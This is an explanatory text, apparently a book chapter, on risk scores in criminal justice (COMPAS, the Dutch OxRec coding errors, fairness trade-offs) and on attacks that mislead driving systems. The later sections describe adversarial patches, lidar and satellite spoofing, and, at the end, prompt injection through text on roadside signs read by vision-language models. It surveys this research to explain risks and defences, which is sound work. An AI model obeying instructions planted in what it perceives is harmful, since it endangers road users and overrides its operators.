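Even with accurate records and local data, serious violence would be hard to predict, because few defendants are arrested for it while their case is pending. Pollanen puts the share at 2% to 5% in most American jurisdictions, counting only arrests for violent felonies.

In public data from Broward County, Florida, the COMPAS violence flag identified 39.6% of the people who were later arrested for violence (its sensitivity). It also flagged 9.2% of those who were not (its false positive rate). The table applies both rates to 10,000 defendants, 3% of whom would be arrested for serious violence if released.

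| | Violent arrest | No violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 119 | 892 | 1,011 |
| Not flagged | 181 | 8,808 | 8,989 |
| All | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,011 people with a flag, 892 would not be arrested for violence, so the flag is wrong about seven times in eight. Even a false positive rate of 9.2% produces this many errors because it applies to the 9,700 people who would not be arrested for violence, while the sensitivity applies to only the 300 who would.

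Pollanen turns this into a general limit using the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. For COMPAS it is 39.6% divided by 9.2%, or 4.3. A flag multiplies the odds of violence by this ratio. At a base rate of 3%, the flag raises the odds from 3 to 97 to about 13 to 97, a probability of 12%. To reach even odds, the ratio would have to be 97/3, or about 32.

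If π is the base rate and α is the positive predictive value a court wants, the likelihood ratio must be at least α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π. The last column of the table below shows the positive predictive value of a flag with COMPAS's likelihood ratio.

| Base rate | Ratio needed for 25% correct | Ratio needed for 50% correct | Share correct at a ratio of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 32% |
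| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 18% |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 12% |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 8% |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 4% |

Pollanen estimates that current instruments achieve likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. He calls the gap between these and the required ratios the likelihood ratio wall. Recalibration cannot close this gap because it changes the probabilities attached to the scores, not how people are ranked. If a court adjusts its cut-off to match, it flags the same defendants as before.

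The arithmetic correctly applies a standard rule of probability, but the estimate for current instruments is less certain. The ratio of 4.3 comes from one county, where a broader definition of violent reoffending raised the base rate to 17.3% and 47% of the flags were correct. Applying the ratio to a base rate of 3% assumes that COMPAS would distinguish reoffenders from others equally well for a rarer and more serious outcome, and nobody has shown that it would. Pollanen mostly infers the ratio for other instruments from the AUC, which was 0.64 to 0.66 for violence in a statewide validation of the Public Safety Assessment.

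A court could also raise the cut-off, because the ratio usually increases as the flag becomes more selective. Pollanen replies that the flag would then miss most of the people it is meant to find. A rough calculation from the COMPAS figures supports him. It assumes that the scores of violent and non-violent people follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off strict enough for a ratio of 32 would then flag four or five of the 10,000 defendants. About half of those flags would be correct, but the court would miss roughly 298 of the 300 people who would be arrested for violence.

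Critics can object that the base rates come from defendants whom judges released, who are probably less dangerous than those in jail. Pollanen says this makes his analysis conservative, but it does the opposite, because a higher true base rate would lower the ratio that a flag needs. His better answer is that doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% still leaves a required ratio of about 16, well above any he finds in current use.

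The flags can still be useful despite this argument. In the worked example, 12% of flagged defendants and 2% of the others would be arrested for violence, a sixfold difference. That may be enough to justify a phone call before each hearing or an offer of treatment. Jailing someone needs a stronger justification, and at these rates a court would have to jail eight or nine flagged people to prevent one violent arrest, even if jail always prevented it. Pollanen uses 50% as a familiar reference point and acknowledges that bail law sets no such figure. The limit also applies to a judge who predicts violence without software, so abandoning the score would not avoid it.

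Someone who sees only the label learns none of this. Pollanen proposes that a report with a violence flag should also state how often such flags are correct. A number helps because the Dutch instruments set different thresholds for "high" risk. OxRec uses the word from 50% for any reoffending and from 30% for violence, while Static-99R uses it from 19.6%. The Dutch software shows probation officers the category without the percentage, so an officer used to OxRec could easily read "high" as "more likely than not" about a man with a one-in-five chance of reoffending.

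### Two swapped formulas

The Dutch software did not calculate OxRec as its developers intended. The inspectorate compared the program's code with the published formula and found three faults, all of which had been there since 2018.

The most serious error was that the software swapped two versions of the formula, one meant for prisoners and one for everyone else, so prisoners' estimates came out too low and other people's too high. This mattered because the two groups appear to differ in risk. In the Netherlands, nearly half of former prisoners are back in contact with the justice system within two years, compared with about 34% of people who had community service or probation supervision, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026).

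The software also wrongly classed prisoners who had served less than six months as people outside prison. This would have given them the wrong formula, but the formulas were swapped, so they received the right one by accident. Correcting only the swap would have given these prisoners the wrong formula.

The last fault was a wrong weight for drug problems. In calculating the risk of any reoffending, the software used 0.512 instead of 0.571. OxRec adds up a person's weights and uses the total to scale the underlying rate of reoffending, so the error lowered that rate by about 6% for people with drug problems. Leaving aside the Dutch recalibration, a drug user with a correct risk of 50% would get an estimate of roughly 48%, which would move him from high risk to medium.

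Two further problems came from decisions about the formula, not from faulty code. The Swedish version included severe mental illness, such as psychosis, as a factor. The Dutch test data lacked this information, so the Dutch version treats everyone as free of such illness, and its estimates are too low for people who have it. Probation officers cannot enter the diagnosis.

The Swedish version also included a question about migration background, which the Dutch service left out because using it would have been direct ethnic discrimination. The developers gave everyone 30.75% of the question's full weight in place of their own answer, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. This average works for predicting how many people in a group will reoffend, but it is a poor substitute for a person's own answer when scoring that person. If the developers had refitted the formula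 without the question, the other weights would have adjusted to its absence.

The inspectorate did not assess the scientific quality of OxRec. The three coding faults were in the probation service's own software. Responsibility for the missing question on mental illness is more mixed, because it was first left out in the test that the developers ran for the service.

### What the 21% means

To measure the combined effect, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid generated every possible set of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each set it calculated the risk twice, once as the developers had specified and once as the Dutch software did. The two results never matched exactly. The software's estimate of the risk of any reoffending was too low in 75% of the sets, by 4.9 percentage points on average. In the rest it was too high, by 6.2 points on average. Some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points.

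Many of these errors left the person in the same risk category, as the table shows.

| Category given by the Dutch software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Swapping the two formulas therefore put about 21% of the sets in the wrong category for any reoffending, and roughly two thirds of those should have been in a higher one. The swap had a smaller effect on violent reoffending because the formulas differ less for that outcome.

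The inspectorate presents the 21% as an estimate of how often the category would have been different, but the simulation gives each set of answers the same weight. A married 19-year-old with a high income and a long prison sentence counts as much as a far more common kind of client, so the share among real cases could be higher or lower. The probation service used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, but the simulation doesn't show that 21% of those uses, some 9,000 a year, produced a wrong category. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) reported that about a quarter of the service's advice contained a wrong assessment, but the simulation doesn't support the larger figure or the claim about actual advice.

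The comparison also seems to treat the Swedish formula, including migration background, as correct. If so, repairing the code would still leave some disagreement, because the Dutch service removed the question about migration background, with good reason.

### Neighbourhood and income

Two of OxRec's remaining inputs, a score for the person's neighbourhood and his income, may bring ethnicity back indirectly. In 2020 the Dutch professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The minister responsible replied that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not ethnicity. This does not answer the objection, because a measure of socio-economic status can still correlate with ethnicity.

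The Netherlands' human rights institute classes neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Its guidelines allow an organisation to use them only if it can show, among other things, that they substantially improve the prediction and that no reasonable alternative exists. The probation service had not compared OxRec with and without them. It had said, as reassurance, that the neighbourhood score changed results by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. But the inspectorate concluded that a factor with so little effect probably does not improve the prediction enough to justify its use.

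The government has defended using such facts in principle. Coenradie and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) records a parliamentary exchange in which the state secretary for justice agreed that neighbourhood, income and education correlate with reoffending and that ignoring them could make estimates less realistic. She said that the service would remove a variable only if it led to unjustified distinctions. But if the police record more of the crime in poor neighbourhoods, as in the example of the two districts, some of the correlation reflects policing. Comparing OxRec's accuracy with and without these questions would not show how much if the comparison used the same police records.

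### Seven years without a check

The developers had published OxRec, including its weights, so anyone with access to the Dutch software could have checked for the swapped formulas by entering data for a few invented people and comparing the results with a hand calculation. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service had too few software tests to catch the error. Three organisations provide probation in the Netherlands, and none of them had made one person or body responsible for the algorithms. Expertise was scattered among them, and they had no schedule for validating the scores again.

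The test before the launch could not catch the fault, because it assessed the developers' formula and not the program that later ran on probation officers' computers. The AUC of 0.68 therefore describes a version of OxRec that the service never used. Officers were unlikely to notice the fault from experience, because they could not see the weights and often never learn whether a client reoffends. The fault affected every case, much as one fault affected all of Waymo's cars, but people could see that something was wrong from where Waymo's cars ended up.

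The inspectorate warned the three organisations in July 2025. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the ministry sent the inspectorate's report to parliament. The ministry said an orderly pause had required careful preparation. Officers kept using a score with known defects for about seven months after the warning, although the worst defect, the swap, had been corrected for the last part of that time.

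Nobody knows how the errors affected people. The inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, but it did not study how the scores had influenced the service's advice or the courts' sentences. Officers could depart from the score, so a wrong category did not automatically produce wrong advice. The ministry says that nobody can now reconstruct what an officer would have recommended with the correct category. When Coenradie, a member of parliament, asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably been punished too heavily because of an algorithm, the answer was no. This is weak reassurance, because the ministry had already told parliament that the effect could not be traced. The question also did not cover the more common error, an estimate that was too low. Such an estimate could have led to a person getting less supervision or treatment than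 he needed, and neither he nor a later victim would have had reason to suspect the software.

During the pause, officers assess the risk of reoffending with their usual structured questionnaire, and a colleague may review the result. The service intends to bring OxRec back after fully checking the software and investigating the disputed variables. It is also repeating the Dutch validation, according to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the tool's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register. The ministry told parliament to expect a progress report in autumn 2026.

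## Can a risk score be fair to every group at once?

A risk score can use accurate records and correct code and still make different mistakes about different groups. This was the issue in the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score sold by the company Northpointe. In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Both sides had measured correctly but had used different measures of fairness.

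### What ProPublica found

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores draw on 137 questions, according to ProPublica. Race is not an input, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that age is, and that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones.

For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked whether each had been arrested again within two years. The main comparison covers 7,214 people and counts a medium or high score as a flag.

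| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have received a low score. Raising the cut-off, which some critics thought was too low, does not remove the gap. When the reporters flagged only the high scores, the false positive rate was 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

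*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a mistake in the data. Among people whose records covered less than two years, the reporters had left out those without a new arrest but kept those with one. This raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but the positive predictive value depends on the base rate and, by a rough calculation, falls from 61% to about 52% for all defendants together. The racial gap in error rates therefore remains after the correction, but COMPAS's flags were less reliable than either side's figures suggested.

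### What Northpointe found

Northpointe relied on the last row of the table. A judge who sees a flag cannot know whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs to know how often flagged defendants do. That rate was similar for Black and white defendants, a property called predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirms that COMPAS had this property at the cut-offs in dispute and was also roughly calibrated for both groups. Without calibration, judges would have had a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

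ProPublica and Northpointe used different denominators to measure the same errors. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. ProPublica focused on their share of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, which was 45%. Northpointe focused on their share of the 2,174 Black defendants who were flagged, which was 37%. COMPAS also flagged 349 white defendants who had no new arrest. They were 23% of the white defendants with no new arrest and 41% of those flagged. The error rate was therefore higher for Black defendants on ProPublica's measure and slightly higher for white defendants on Northpointe's.

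### Why the two measures conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN will have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

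FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table applies the formula to two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
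| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Group A has a higher false positive rate because it has more correct flags, and therefore more wrong ones, and fewer people with no new arrest. If the developers required a 17% false positive rate for Group A too, while keeping 60% of its flags correct, the score could flag only about 214 people in the group and would miss 74% of the group's members who had a new arrest. The groups would then have unequal false negative rates instead.

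The formula also explains much of the Broward result. If the PPV and FNR for each group had matched ProPublica's figures for all defendants, the difference in base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%.

Chouldechova's result concerns a single cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar one for the probabilities themselves. They ask for three things:

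- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- People with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

In the core of the proof, x is the average score for people with no new arrest and y is the average for people with one. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p, so p = py + (1 − p)x. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). Since x and y are the same for both groups, their base rates must be equal. The only exception is a score that is never wrong, where x = 0 and y = 1 and the right-hand side would require dividing by zero.

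All three conditions can therefore hold only when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Equal base rates make this possible but do not guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the groups are close to one of these two cases. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risk unaided faces the same limit.

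### Choosing a measure by what a flag does

If a score cannot be equal on every measure, a court has to decide which inequality does the most harm. Chouldechova uses a simple policy in which everyone flagged gets the stricter of two penalties. Suppose a flag means 60 days in jail and no flag means none. Among defendants who would not be arrested again, at ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants would spend an average of 27 days in jail and white defendants 14. The 13-day gap is the 60-day difference between the penalties multiplied by the difference between the two groups' false positive rates.

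The false positive rate is a natural measure when a flag leads to jail. But some instruments are meant to direct help to people, and then the person who loses out is someone who needs help but has a low score. If a flag in Broward had led to drug treatment, the false negative rates would have mattered more, and white defendants would have been worse off.

The same calculation suggests that policymakers could leave the score unchanged and shrink the gap between the two penalties. If flagged defendants got a reminder call and a lift to court instead of jail, a wrong flag would do little harm, and a racial difference in wrong flags would matter much less. Judges would still need to treat defendants with equal scores alike, which they may not do when they depart from a recommendation.

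Neither side's measure is safe to use alone. Suppose the police arrest another 500 people from Group A for trivial matters, and none of them is flagged or arrested again. The group's false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, but the same 200 people are still wrongly flagged. Calibration can mislead as well. A score that gave everyone in Group A a 50% risk and everyone in Group B a 30% risk would be perfectly calibrated for both groups, but with a cut-off of 40% it would flag all of Group A and nobody in Group B.

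### Different cut-offs for different groups

A court could reduce the gap in false positive rates by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants. In Broward, their rate was 45% when scores of 5 and above were flagged, and 16% when only scores of 8 and above were. A cut-off between 5 and 8 would bring it close to the 23% for white defendants. But the court would then flag a white defendant who scored 5 and not a Black defendant with the same score, although their recorded risk was about the same.

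That is also the legal objection, because courts in the United States allow the state to classify people by race only in narrow circumstances, and a separate cut-off for each race is an explicit classification. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) answer with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's argument that developers may be able to use race when deciding which other facts a model should include. For example, unemployment might predict a new arrest in one group but not in another. Even if Hellman is right, her argument gives little support to separate cut-offs, which treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

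Ignoring group membership can also be unfair. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Taking account of sex would have made these scores more accurate, and a general rule against group-specific scoring would prevent such improvements.

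### Questioning the base rates

The conflict arises because base rates differ, but the Broward rates are based on arrests, which may reflect policing as well as behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of people arrested for drug offences. If the two groups offended at equal rates, a score could in principle be fair on all the measures above. Nobody could confirm this from arrest records, because a score that was fair by the true rates would look badly calibrated against those records.

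Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest leaving drug arrests out of recidivism prediction. This is sensible where the evidence of unequal policing is strong, but it would not necessarily make the remaining base rates equal. Without reliable records of who commits crimes, it is hard to show whether offending rates differ between groups.

### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

A fairness constraint requires a model to give different groups equal results on some measure. The usual objection is that this makes the public less safe. A court that can jail 100 people prevents the most new arrests by jailing the 100 with the highest risk. To equalise error rates between groups, it may have to release some of them and jail lower-risk people instead.

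Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that critics have overstated this drawback. They trained a logistic regression on the Broward data as a stand-in for COMPAS. They then used software to search for versions that flagged the same share of Black people as of everyone else and, separately, for versions with equal error rates for the two groups. After correcting the data error that Barenstein found, they compared the predictions with later arrests. The table adds up their results for 1,244 people, of whom 441 were arrested again.

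| Constraint | Model | Flags | Wrong flags | New arrests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share flagged | Ordinary | 300 | 90 | 231 |
| Equal share flagged | Constrained | 23 | 3 | 421 |
| Equal error rates | Ordinary | 431 | 141 | 151 |
| Equal error rates | Constrained | 219 | 39 | 261 |

With the first constraint, the model came close to equality mostly by flagging hardly anyone. A rule that flagged nobody would meet this constraint perfectly but be useless for prediction. The drop in wrong flags from 90 to 3 is therefore weak evidence that a model can be made fair without losing much of its predictive value.

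The second result is more encouraging. Total errors rose only from 292 to 300, and the gap in false positive rates between Black defendants and everyone else fell from about 17 percentage points to 5. But the constrained model flagged only 219 people, half as many as the ordinary model, and an ordinary model with a stricter cut-off would also have made fewer wrong flags. Comparing the constrained model with an ordinary one that flagged the same number of people would show how much of the improvement came from the constraint.

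Under the second constraint, the algorithm wrongly flagged 102 fewer people but missed 110 more who were arrested again. As with any choice of cut-off, whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai mainly reply that a missed arrest is not necessarily a missed crime. If the police arrest Black people too readily, a model that predicts fewer of those arrests may be no worse at predicting offences. This is correct in principle, but it does not explain all of the additional missed arrests. Among people who were not Black, the second constraint raised the number of missed arrests from 89 to 128, an increase that bias against Black people cannot explain. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also concede that a constraint could correct too much or too little, since nobody knows exactly how biased the arrest records are.

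The article's estimate of bias does not settle that question. It reports that Black people received scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and attributes the difference to race. But the variables listed in its appendix include no measure of criminal history, which COMPAS uses and which could explain some of the difference.

The article makes a stronger argument about the choice of model. It cites Black and colleagues (2024), who argue that developers can almost always build several models with about the same accuracy, some of which have less unequal effects than others. They say companies should have a duty to search for these alternatives. Such a search could show whether a model's racial gaps are larger than its accuracy requires, though it would not make every measure equal.

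## How can someone mislead a driving system through what it senses?

People can also cause a driving system to make errors deliberately, because it acts on light, laser pulses and radio signals from public places, which they can alter without touching the car or its software. In laboratory tests, a printed pattern beside the road has often caused a dangerous mistake. Researchers succeeded much less often when they tested similar patterns on cars sold to the public.

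### Why a small change can alter the output

A computer stores a camera image as a long list of numbers, and a recognition model combines them into a score for each possible label. Suppose a simple model takes 100,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, and adds the results. A total above zero means "stop sign", and a particular sign scores 0.8. Someone then changes every brightness value by 0.01, which is hard to see, raising or lowering each one so that the total falls. Together the changes lower the total by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1. The score is now −0.2, so the model no longer reports a stop sign.

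Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.003, so ordinary image noise rarely misleads the system the way a calculated pattern can.

Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave roughly like one for small changes to a single image. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate the best direction to change each pixel. Without the weights, an attacker can submit many slightly different images and keep the changes that work, or calculate the changes on another model and hope they also work on the target.

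On the road, the camera sees the pattern from changing distances and angles, so the attacker needs one that works on average:

maximise, over δ in S, the average over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

Here x is the original scene and δ is the change to it. S is the set of changes the attacker allows, such as those too small to notice or those a printer can reproduce on a poster. Each t is a viewing condition, meaning a distance, an angle and a light level. The model is f, the correct answer is y, and L measures how wrong the model's output is. An attacker who wants a particular mistake, such as making the model read a speed limit as higher than it is, instead looks for the change that brings the output closest to that mistake.

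The choice of S matters a lot in practice. In *CHAI*, a study of attacks on robots and vehicles, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) point out that small changes often fail in the real world because of noise and varying conditions. Attacks on real objects therefore tend to use a patch, a strong pattern in a limited area. People can see the patch, but they may take it for graffiti or an advertisement.

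### Altered signs and cars on sale

Eykholt and colleagues showed early on that simple stickers could defeat traffic-sign recognition, according to *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026). *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial traffic-sign recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car's system in real driving conditions. This showed that the attack was possible, but not how many other cars it would work on.

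In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on four car models, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They estimated that the test covered at least 33% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They worked outdoors on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to keep the conditions similar.

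Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a commercial system. But they were not as reliable across different car models and types of sign, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had reported for models used in research.

This is good evidence that the published attacks do not work on commercial cars in general. It doesn't show that a new attack would fail, particularly one developed on the target car. The results might also differ in rain or at night.

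The failures may be partly due to differences between the cars' private models and the open models on which researchers develop patches. Wang and colleagues also found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car no longer needs to respond to it, for instance after passing it. They call this spatial memorisation, and it has opposite effects on hiding a sign and faking one.

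Suppose a car has m chances to recognise a sign as it approaches the sign, and an attack succeeds at each chance independently with probability x. To hide a real stop sign, the attack has to succeed every time, because a single correct detection stays in the car's memory. The probability of this is x^m. A fake sign has to fool the car only once, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. The table gives both results for five chances.

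| Success at each chance | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 77% | Almost 100% |

A patch that fools the model in half of all images would almost always fail to hide a sign from a car that stores its earlier detections, even though the patch would look like a serious threat in an ordinary laboratory test.

Assuming independence exaggerates the gap between hiding and faking, because a patch that works from 20 metres away will often work from 19. If all the attempts succeeded or failed together, hiding and faking would both have probability x. The real probabilities are probably between x and the figures in the table, but under this model hiding is never easier than faking.

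Hiding a sign from a slower car is harder because the car has more time to recognise it, so a test at low speed could underestimate the risk in normal traffic.

Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor in the low success rates. Memory makes it easier to fake a sign, so it could not explain why an attempt to do so failed. With only four car models, it is also hard to separate the effect of memory from the effects of the many other differences between them.

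Memory protects a driving system against missed signs, but it also makes false ones last. A stored map can help with both problems, because it can include a stop sign that the camera misses and give the car reason to doubt one that should not be there. But a car that ignored every sign missing from its map would also ignore real temporary signs, and Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows how dangerous that could be.

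### False and missing laser returns

A lidar scanner calculates distance by multiplying a laser pulse's travel time by the speed of light and halving the result, so a pulse that returns 100 nanoseconds later makes the object appear 15 metres farther away. An attacker who fires laser pulses at the scanner can create false points or overwrite real ones.

*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of such attacks, lists what the attacker needs to control. To fake a convincing car, the attacker needs enough points, at the right distances and in the right shape. If the target is moving, the attacker must also keep the false pulses synchronised with it, which is much harder than attacking a parked car.

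For years this was a good reason to doubt that the attack mattered outside the laboratory. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) weakened it in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* by building a system that detects, tracks and aims at a moving vehicle's scanner. They also developed an attack that removes real objects from the scan. They report that it can work even on recent scanners with pulse fingerprinting, which helps a scanner distinguish its own pulses from others.

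The removal test used a research vehicle, not a commercial robotaxi. The vehicle ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and drove at 5 km/h on a private road at night, in conditions far from those on a city street. The team chose the low speed to avoid damaging the site.

Mirrors are a cheaper way to mislead a scanner. The scanner's software locates objects as if each pulse travelled straight out and back, but a mirror sends the pulse elsewhere. The scan may then show an object in the wrong place or miss the mirrored surface itself. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested this in controlled experiments with real equipment and reported that mirrors disrupted object detection in Autoware and triggered hazardous driving. It tried further arrangements safely in the CARLA driving simulator. Pulse fingerprinting offers no obvious protection, because the returning pulses are the scanner's own.

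A corrupted scan does not necessarily cause a crash. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, follows each attack through the later stages of the driving system. Removing an object from the lidar scan leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates sensor fusion, the step that combines data from different sensors, and the attacker can keep up the interference at close range and on a moving target. If the cameras or radar still detect the pedestrian, and the software gives their data enough weight, the car can still brake.

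Using several types of sensor is a valuable defence, but engineers still have to decide what the car does when the sensors' readings conflict. If the car brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle, it is hard to hide a real obstacle from it, but an attacker can stop it by making a single sensor detect something that isn't there. Requiring two sensors to agree makes false obstacles harder to create. However, if only two sensors are working, hiding a real object from one of them may be enough to keep the car from braking. Uber's engineers faced a version of this choice when they delayed braking to avoid false alarms.

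### False positions

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations. If an imitation arrives 100 nanoseconds late, the receiver overestimates its distance from that satellite by about 30 metres. An attacker who uses a consistent set of delays can choose the position the receiver calculates.

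False satellite signals are most dangerous for a vehicle that relies heavily on satellites to locate itself. Robotaxis like Waymo's match sensor readings to a stored map, which gives a much more precise position than satellites do. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) says that only lidar can currently achieve the centimetre-level accuracy needed for map-based driving. A false satellite signal would conflict with the position found from the map, and the software could reject the signal.

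An attacker can also make a vehicle misjudge its position on a map. *SLAMSpoof* did this by using false laser returns to disrupt the software that aligns a scan with the map. In real-world tests on ground vehicles, the attack shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, for all three localisation algorithms tested. A car with that error might detect its surroundings correctly and still leave the road, or ignore a traffic light because it had matched the light to the wrong lane.

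*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, because buildings and poles give the software plenty of genuine points to align. The team designed a new attack that changes the false points over time and reported much higher success in cities and indoors.

Nagata and colleagues also propose a defence that uses the car's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. These sensors need no signal from outside, so a false laser return cannot affect them. If the map match jumps four metres sideways in a tenth of a second and the inertial sensors register no such movement, the software can discard the match. The team reports that the defence detected the attacks accurately and reduced the position error.

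A gradual attack is harder to catch with this method. A false drift of 10 centimetres per second would take 40 seconds to move the car's estimated position by four metres, and inertial estimates also become less accurate over that time. Cameras that track the lane markings could provide another check when the markings are visible.

### Vision-language models

The attacks above each target one stage, such as sign detection or localisation. If the system uses a vision-language model, an attacker can try to change the driving decision directly. The 2026 patch study tested three research models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, the car approached a pedestrian on a crossing, and the patch was in the advertising panel of a bus shelter. In another, a patch on a motorway billboard was meant to make the model recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

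The models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in roughly three-quarters of the images. The researchers sampled an image every half-second, and the bad advice lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 images in a row, or about three to four seconds. In that time, a car travels more than 25 metres at 30 km/h, the speed in the crossing test. Bad advice that lasts this long could also get past a common defence, which is to ignore any output that appears for only a moment.

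A patch designed for one model may also work on another. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested patches made for each of the same three models on the other two. The patches kept 73% to 91% of their original success rate. If a patch worked in 80% of images on its own model and kept 80% of that success rate on another, it would work in 64% of images there.

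Fernandez and colleagues attribute much of this to similar vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the language model. Buying models from different suppliers may therefore protect less than it seems to if the suppliers started from the same encoder. But these results don't show that the patches would transfer to a commercial car with a private encoder and extra sensors, and the sign-recognition tests are a reason to doubt it.

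Camouflage covers a whole object instead of one flat area, so it can work from more directions. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern calculated for the surface of another vehicle. In simulation, it made the driving model Dolphins give a wrong driving plan in 78% of cases but misperceive the scene in only 28%. A random pattern had no effect on either measure. If these figures are right, checking whether a model can name the objects it sees would miss many of its wrong plans.

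### Written text that a model treats as an instruction

Someone can mislead a driving system that uses a vision-language model by putting instructions on an ordinary roadside sign, which is a form of prompt injection. The vision encoder converts the image of the sign into the same internal form as the operator's written instructions, and the language model processes both together. The system has no dependable way to mark the words on the sign as less authoritative than the operator's.

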